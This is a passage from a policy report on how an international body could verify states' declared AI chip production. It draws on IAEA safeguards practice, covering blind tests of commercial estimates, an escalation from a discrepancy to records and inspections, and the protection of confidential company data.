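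Blind tests would be more convincing than an audit, because they show whether the estimates are right. The IAEA does something similar when it regularly compares results from its network of 26 qualified laboratories, including some in China, Russia and the United States.

To test vendors' estimates of chip production, several companies could give the body unpublished, audited counts, and vendors would estimate the same output without seeing them. Suppose a vendor gives 90% intervals for 20 such cases and its errors are independent. If its intervals contain the true number 90% of the time, it has a 4% chance of missing five or more times. If they contain it only 60% of the time, that chance is 95%. Twenty cases would be enough to expose badly overconfident estimates. Output is probably easier to estimate for companies that volunteer than for one that is hiding chips, so the body should still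 treat a good result with some caution.

Data licenses often forbid the buyer to share the data with anyone else, which would prevent a verification body from showing its evidence to an accused state. The body should negotiate the right to show the data to the parties and to any dispute panel, and to keep it after the subscription ends. If a vendor refuses, the body can still use the data as a lead and build its case from other evidence. For teardowns, the body could buy the chip and commission the work so that it owns the report.

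### From a discrepancy to a finding

Suppose a state declares that it made a million AI chips in a quarter, and a vendor estimates 1.45 million. The verifier should first check that the two numbers measure the same thing. If the vendor counted dies, and 300,000 of the chips have two dies each, its estimate amounts to 1.15 million chips. If the vendor's quarter also had 14 weeks and the state's had 13, the comparable figure is about 1.07 million. These adjustments reduce the gap from 45 percent to 7 percent, well within the usual error of an outside estimate. The verifier does not need to report a discrepancy outside the body if this check resolves it.

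If the remaining gap is above the agreed threshold, the verifier asks the state to explain it. Commercial data alone can justify this step because a question does little harm to an honest state. The IAEA questioned Iran about undeclared sites under specific articles of its agreements, and gave Iran detailed information about the basis for its questions. A chip verifier that bought data under a restrictive license could not share that kind of detail with the state.

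A correction that resolves one discrepancy may create another. In March 2022 the IAEA found a discrepancy in the amount of uranium that Iran had dissolved at a conversion plant. Iran sent corrected accounts almost two years later, and the agency considered the discrepancy resolved. But the corrected accounts implied that waste from a laboratory had contained less uranium than Iran had declared two decades earlier, so the laboratory's accounts no longer balanced. A chip verifier should therefore recalculate every related account after a correction.

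The third step is to request records, such as packaging logs, memory deliveries and lists of unused serial numbers. These are much more sensitive than a production total, so the verifier should need stronger grounds to request them. A reasonable minimum would be two commercial estimates that rely on different records, at least one of them outside the accused company's control. The request should also be limited to records relevant to the discrepancy, so a discrepancy in packaging would not justify asking for a chip's design.

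If the records don't explain the gap, inspectors should visit the factory, its warehouses or its packaging supplier. They can count finished chips, compare wafer logs with machine records and check serial numbers. Commercial data can help them choose where to go. An image of a new building or an unexplained shipment to a warehouse could justify a visit there even without a production estimate. However, the agreement has to state what evidence entitles the body to an inspection, or a state can refuse, as Iran did at Isfahan. Baker notes that the IAEA agreements known as Additional Protocols make it politically much easier to inspect suspect sites, and that inspectors use the power far more often under them.

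A finding that a state hid chips should rest on the chips themselves, on authenticated records or on a physical count. An outside estimate can support the finding but should not be the main proof. If the state refuses access, the body can still find that the state broke its duty to cooperate, without knowing how much is missing. The IAEA's board did this in June 2025, when it found that Iran's failures since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material amounted to non-compliance.

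The ruling came more than six years after inspectors took samples at Turquzabad. A chip agreement would have to work much faster. It could, for example, set deadlines of 30 days each for the explanation, the records and the inspection, or about three months in total.

### Protecting company data

International inspectors already have a duty of confidentiality. A resolution on Iran, reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), refers to the IAEA's duty to protect "commercial, technological and industrial secrets". Krawec suggests that a verification body should receive lists of AI hardware in confidence, just as states' nuclear declarations are submitted in confidence.

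Early knowledge of chip production data is worth money, a problem nuclear inspectors rarely face. A verifier might learn Nvidia's quarterly output before its shareholders do. Staff with access should not own or trade shares in chip companies, and the body should record who opens each file. Different people should read confidential declarations and talk to data vendors. Otherwise, an analyst could reveal what a company had declared by asking a vendor such as SemiAnalysis a pointed question about one product.

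The verifier might not need to see the records for some comparisons. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes confidential computing, a feature of recent chips that lets two parties run code they have both reviewed on data that each keeps private, and learn only the result. The board discusses it for testing AI models, but a packaging company and a memory supplier could use it to compare deliveries and report only whether the totals match. The board warns that this protection would probably not hold against every state-level attacker.

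If a verifier could keep asking whether a company's output was above a chosen number, each yes-or-no answer could halve the range of possible values, and ten answers would narrow it about a thousandfold. Daley recommends testing how much information a system leaks under repeated questions and limiting how long the body keeps the data. For production records, the agreement could fix the questions in advance and allow each one only once a quarter.
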